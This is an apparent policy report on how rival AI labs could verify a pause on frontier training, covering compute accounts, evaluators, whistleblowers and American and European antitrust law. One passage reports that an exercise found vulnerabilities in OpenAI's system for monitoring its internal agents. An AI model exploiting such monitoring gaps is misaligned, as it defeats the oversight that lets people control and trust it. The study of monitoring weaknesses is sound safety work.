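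OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants labs to use such figures as "common limits". Each lab would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a lab could stop pretraining, continue with reinforcement learning and still show a flat line. Broader capability indices also have not bent in the way OpenAI's loss has. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis for this gap, which METR researchers suggested on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

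Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement, because the test text is OpenAI's private code, and a lab that wanted to cheat could leave a model off the chart. The method is slow as well. Nine months passed between the bend and the publication that revealed it, and OpenAI chose when to publish. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but that the scores of internal models rule this out.

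### Staff who report

The formula for how long an embargo stays secret also estimates how quickly inspectors would learn of a secret training run from someone who knows about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 1% chance of reporting the run in any month. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it within a month is 87%. The chance falls to about 40% if 50 know, and about 10% if ten know. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a run, so inspectors will probably get fewer reports and need the other methods more.

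People who report a secret run also need protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of that law. A secret run during a voluntary pause would break a contract between companies, but it may not pose such a danger or violate SB 53, so the law may not protect those who report it. The labs could fill this gap by promising in the agreement not to dismiss or sue anyone who reports to the auditor.

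### What would count as a breach

An inspector can no longer verify a pause by looking only for large training runs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a model's capability as the product of its training compute and "compute multipliers", better methods that get more out of the same computation. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. An inspector who measured only the size of training runs would therefore have seen nothing unusual while the company's measured progress roughly doubled.

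What the labs would have to stop depends on what caused the doubling, and people who have studied the figures disagree. METR attributes the doubling mostly to AI's help with research, which would point to limits on how labs use their own models. The thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models had a similar jump in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI, in which case a limit on that kind of training would do more.

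Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of that acceleration to AI, because a company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. In the paper's model, progress in methods is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. A lab that cut its research compute by 90% and kept its labour the same would still make about 35% of its former progress. If AI also multiplied its labour by ten, progress would be about 26% faster than before the cut. AI researchers run on chips too, so a cap on research compute would make that tenfold increase much harder to reach if it counted their computing, but might achieve nothing if it didn't.

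Ease of checking is probably the best argument for defining a breach by what a lab does. The agreement could forbid training runs above a certain size, research compute above a cap, and capability research that uses any model newer than an agreed date. An auditor can check the first two against records. To check the third, the auditor needs to know why staff used a model, which logs of their requests would help to show.

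Those logs are only as reliable as the system that makes them, so if a company can't fully see what its own agents do, an evaluator who reads its logs can't either. Bot Mutiny reports that a three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems.

Measured capability would work better as a reason to investigate than as the definition of a breach, because an estimate that ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 is too uncertain to justify a penalty. If Elm's internal test scores rise during a pause, the evaluators should ask why within the week. No rule can prevent all progress, since a researcher can still have a good idea in month two and save it for month seven.

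### Evaluators who know everyone's secrets

An evaluator with access to several labs knows more about the race between them than any one lab does. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

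Evaluators can leak information between labs without being dishonest. An evaluator who has seen one lab abandon a training method may ask the next lab sharper questions about it, and so give that lab a hint. Evaluators also change jobs. During the Anthropic assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

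An access agreement is therefore itself an embargo, with a small group of insiders and rules about how they may use what they learn. The main penalty is also the same, since an evaluator who leaked would lose access at every lab. But an access agreement has no natural end, because a training method stays valuable until rivals find it for themselves, whereas a software flaw loses its value once everyone has the patch. Redactions could expire after, say, 18 months, letting the public read METR's evidence when most of it would be out of date.

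Labs could reduce the risk further by having evaluators use a separate team for each company and ask every company the same fixed list of questions. The report to rivals could be as short as "Elm has started no run above the limit since 1 March and has refused us nothing", which would reveal almost no trade secrets and need far fewer redactions than an explanation of how fast Elm is improving. But rivals would have to trust the evaluator completely. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. That pressure would be much stronger on an evaluator whose report could restart a race.

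### How much sooner cheating would come to light

| Method | When a large secret run might show | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Days to weeks with free access, about three months at the pace of METR's assessment | In use at Anthropic |
| Compute accounts | About a month, if the run is large enough | Labs have the records, but no outside audit is known |
| Power meters | Hours for a whole site, perhaps never for a small share of one | Meters exist, but no agreement to share readings |
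| Chip sales and satellite images | Months | Partly in use for other purposes |
| Published loss figures | Nine months in OpenAI's case | Two labs have published theirs |
| Staff reports | Unpredictable | Some legal protection |
| Logs built into chips | A month or two | Proposed, with some components available |

The times are rough estimates, except for those from METR's work. Several weak methods together can do much better than one. If a single method has a 30% chance of exposing a secret run in any month, it will do so within three months about 66% of the time. Three such methods would do so about 96% of the time if they failed independently. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because a small team on undeclared chips could escape evaluators, accountants and colleagues at the same time.

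With evaluators on site and monthly compute accounts, a lab could probably detect a rival's large secret training run within one to three months. The pause in the earlier two-lab example could survive a detection lag of three to six months, depending on how soon the labs expected the race to end, so current methods might be barely good enough for large runs. They are much worse at detecting improvements that come from thousands of small experiments run by AI. Detecting those could easily take more than six months, and some of the cheating might never be discovered.

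These figures also assume that every lab lets evaluators in. A lab that only published its own numbers could still work in secret for most of a year, and its rivals would have to plan for that no matter how open they were.

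## Antitrust law and agreements between rival labs

Every method of checking on a rival depends on the labs being legally allowed to sign a pause agreement. American antitrust law makes that doubtful because it limits agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026) concluded in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against such an agreement even if the labs could verify each other's compliance.

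### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since 1911 the Supreme Court has read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would cover almost any business contract. A router maker that promises all its output to one shop, for example, can't sell to another. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that decides alone to delay a product doesn't break it, even if its rivals then do the same.

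The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law. State attorneys general and private parties can also sue, and a private party that wins collects three times its losses.

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without hearing any justification. If three competing router makers agree to charge at least $80 for a router, they break the law even if $80 is a fair price. Agreements between competitors to divide up customers or limit output usually get the same treatment.

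Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a better product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Michael Carrier's 2009 survey of the case law found that courts dismissed about 97% of the rule-of-reason cases they decided because the plaintiff failed at the first step.

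### Why embargoes have seldom caused trouble

An embargo is an agreement between competitors about when to release something, so section 1 applies to it. If an Alder customer sued the three router makers over the 46-day wait for Alder's finished patch, the companies would answer that the wait protected everyone who owned a Birch or Cedar router, and so made products in the same market safer. It's hard to think of a less restrictive way to do this, because any early patch reveals the flaw. The three companies also still compete on price, speed and next year's models.

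A company outside the embargo, like the smaller cloud providers that had no warning of Meltdown, might have a better claim because it could call the arrangement a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally weigh the harms and benefits of such an exclusion, unless the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. Published entry conditions like those of the Linux lists would help the members show that they had a good reason for leaving someone out.

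Companies can ask the Justice Department, which can answer in a business review letter, whether it would sue over a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department sent one to the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for utilities, saying that it did not intend to challenge a plan to exchange information about cyberattacks and vulnerabilities, as long as members didn't discuss prices or purchasing plans.

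In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually very technical and very different from prices, output or business plans. In October the department took a similar position in a letter to CyberPoint, a security firm that was building a platform where companies could report attacks anonymously. But these documents only describe what the agencies intend to do, and a private party can still sue.

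Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, competitors don't violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or by helping one another prevent or limit a threat. A security vulnerability counts as a threat indicator. The Act still doesn't permit competitors to fix prices, divide markets, organise boycotts or exchange information about their future competitive plans.

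Congress let this exemption lapse for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and has since relied on short extensions. The current one expires on 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend the protections through 2035. If they lapse again, embargoes would not become illegal, but vendors would have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement.

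Some of the labs' safety work might qualify for the exemption. Threat indicators also include methods of defeating a security control, which could cover a jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool. Evidence that a model can help design a pathogen probably wouldn't qualify, because the threat isn't to computer security. The Act would be very hard to apply to an agreement to stop training, since it protects exchanging information and helping with defence.

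### Why slowing the product is different

Unlike a security embargo, which delays news about a product, a pause delays the product itself. The closest American precedent is a January 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back pollution-control devices, partly by agreeing not to install them before a common date. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers allegedly wanted less protection for the public and the labs say they want more, but a pause would also involve rivals promising not to get ahead of one another.

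Felstead fears that a court would treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output and condemn it per se, and quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily treat such limits this way. In that case, however, the Court weighed the limit's effects on competition, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its members. It still struck down the limit, which restricted how many college football games could be televised. Labs would struggle to make the same argument, since each can build a model without the others. They could more plausibly argue that courts reserve per se condemnation for arrangements they know well, and that no court has yet judged a pause that begins with a failed safety test.

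Even under the rule of reason, the labs might not be able to defend a pause on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that ruling, defendants can't argue that competition itself is bad for the public. The router companies wouldn't need that argument because the people they protected were router customers, who got a safer product, whereas most of the people a pause would protect have never paid a lab anything.

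Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. The legal risk also depends on the design of the pause, which Felstead considers for the four versions Alaga and Schuett propose.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Low | Each lab decides for itself, so there is no agreement |
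| Pausing agreement | High | The labs promise one another to limit supply |
| Mutual auditor | Medium | Each lab signs only with the auditor, but one lab's failed test still stops the others |
| Legal requirement | Low | The labs are obeying a law, not one another |

Felstead points out that a commitment, a duty to notify, verification and penalties all help a pause to hold, but also prove that there was an agreement. The pauses that labs could adopt without a new law therefore carry the least antitrust risk when they lack these terms, which is also when they are least likely to work.

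The damages could be large. Suppose four labs have 10 million American subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a year-long slowdown made those subscriptions worth 5% less. The subscribers' loss of $120 million would be tripled to an award of $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one lab, which would have no right to make the others pay their share. The most valuable AI companies could afford that, and might worry more about claims from business customers, who spend far more, and about a court order to stop coordinating in the middle of a pause.

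### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in federal court in Northern California, seeking triple damages, a court order and a jury trial. The four named plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paid subscriber to those services in the country.

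The plaintiffs argue that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers get less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other leaders' replies as the acceptance, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the companies' motives wouldn't matter if a court condemned the agreement per se.

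The plaintiffs also use the companies' remarks about antitrust law as evidence. Amodei had written in an essay that labs would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and add that no agency has granted a waiver and Congress has passed no exemption. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs cite as proof that the companies meant to coordinate. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

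That argument could discourage other companies from asking whether a safety plan is legal. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision, competitors have been free to lobby the government together, even for rules that would hurt their rivals. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, but a judge may still admit the request as evidence of what the companies intended.

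Communicating in public does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors letters that each named all eight as recipients, asking them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors went along, and the Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that they had spoken to one another. Amodei's essay resembled those letters in that each rival could see that the others were reading it too.

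But the distributors then changed their contracts, while the lab leaders mostly praised an essay and said different things about it. By early December, the companies had no joint text on the pace of development and were still releasing models. Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, but the companies could reply that the work he described was on shared standards, not speed. The plaintiffs must also prove a loss. On the public record, the claim about September looks weak, though the suit gives a good idea of what the labs would face if they signed a real pause agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December.

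### Whether the labs need a waiver

Some antitrust lawyers think the labs can already do most of what they need. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most who replied opposed an exemption. Several thought courts could tell legitimate cooperation from a cartel, though many would welcome guidance. One suggested that a standards organisation might address the safety problems under existing law.

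The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which was later extended, requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's effects on competition instead of condemning it outright. It also limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. Labs could use it for joint research on alignment. But it doesn't protect partners who restrict one another's other research, unless the restriction is needed to prevent misuse of confidential information, so it would be little help with a pause.

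Others think the labs need explicit permission. Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions. He asked for a waiver covering safety conversations, which is much less than permission to stop work together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism, with conditions to stop labs from using it as cover for collusion, rather than a general exemption.

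The third view is that an exemption would be "moat-digging", in the Trump administration's phrase, because it would protect the companies already in the lead. On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic, said that a company asking for both regulations and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells". He argued that such companies want barriers to entry that will insulate them from challenge (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press.

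Critics on the left reach a similar conclusion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes ways to structure safety talks without one. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

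These positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different agreements. Labs can probably share jailbreaks and test results now, as members of the Frontier Model Forum do, but they probably can't sign a binding agreement to pause without serious legal risk. Ferguson's objection is strongest against a broad exemption combined with costly rules for everyone, because small companies would have to pay to comply while the leaders stopped competing. It is weaker against a waiver that expires, covers one named activity and leaves smaller labs free to catch up.

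### Legal routes to an agreement

The easiest step would be new guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a joint inquiry into the subject. Felstead notes that several submissions asked the agencies to protect safety work by AI labs. New guidelines could describe when the agencies would weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Ferguson's remarks make this less likely, but another American official was more open in September, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

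The labs could also ask for a business review letter, which several of the Chamber's experts favoured. They would have to submit a specific plan, so they would need to settle what triggers a pause and what ends it. A letter would reassure an AI lab now less than it would have reassured the utilities in 2000, because the *Buist* plaintiffs are customers and a letter would not stop customers from suing.

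Government supervision offers stronger protection. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a wartime supply law from 1950, companies can make voluntary agreements to address a threat to national defence, and participants who keep to the terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials must sponsor the agreement and oversee the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used section 708 to let makers of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic. An administration that called the AI companies' request moat-digging seems unlikely to sponsor such an agreement.

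In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could fix their members' commissions, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. As currently planned, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not have this defence, because the labs went ahead without federal oversight.

Congress could grant an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. An exemption would need to cover state antitrust law too, or a state could sue over conduct that the federal government had approved. Felstead prefers a law that requires labs to stop when a model passes a set capability threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Such a law would solve the antitrust problem and much of the enforcement problem,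 but Felstead considers it the least likely option in the near term.

### European competition law

An American waiver would not protect the labs from EU law, which covers agreements that affect competition in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids, among others, agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a pause fairly closely. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

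Article 101 has a written exception that the Sherman Act lacks. An agreement can be lawful if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement by makers of washing machines, who had more than 90% of European sales, to stop making or importing the least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as the savings to buyers. Labs could cite that decision to defend a joint hold on unsafe models. A halt to all frontier training would be harder to defend, since it is difficult to show that competition survives when every leading company has stopped.

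Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, although the Commission can give informal guidance. The current attitude in Brussels is not especially helpful to them. In September, Europe's top antitrust enforcer said that competition reduces the risks of AI, and also raised concerns about the need to regulate the companies.

### The pause that looks most like an embargo

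The labs could reduce the legal risk by copying the terms that make embargoes easy to defend.

| Term | In an embargo | In a pause agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | One flaw that the parties can reproduce | One dangerous ability that an outside auditor has confirmed |
| Information shared | Facts about the flaw | The test and its results, but no product plans or release dates |
| What the parties hold back | A patch and the details | The release of models that fail the test |
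| Length | Until a set date | Until a set date, with new evidence needed for any extension |
| Who can join | Any vendor that meets published conditions | Any lab that meets published conditions |
| What stays competitive | Prices, features and new products | Prices, other models and most research |

The release hold among Elm, Fir and Hazel comes close to these terms, since it covered one ability, had a set end date and let the labs keep training. A court would probably still ask why they needed a common date, since each could have held back its own model. The labs could answer that attackers would use whichever model came out first, and the router companies would give much the same answer.

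The 60-day pause among four labs is harder to defend, because Hazel and Oak would stop only to avoid overtaking Elm, and section 1 exists to prevent agreements not to overtake a competitor. Limiting the pause to labs whose models had failed would be much safer legally, but Elm would then have little reason to sign.
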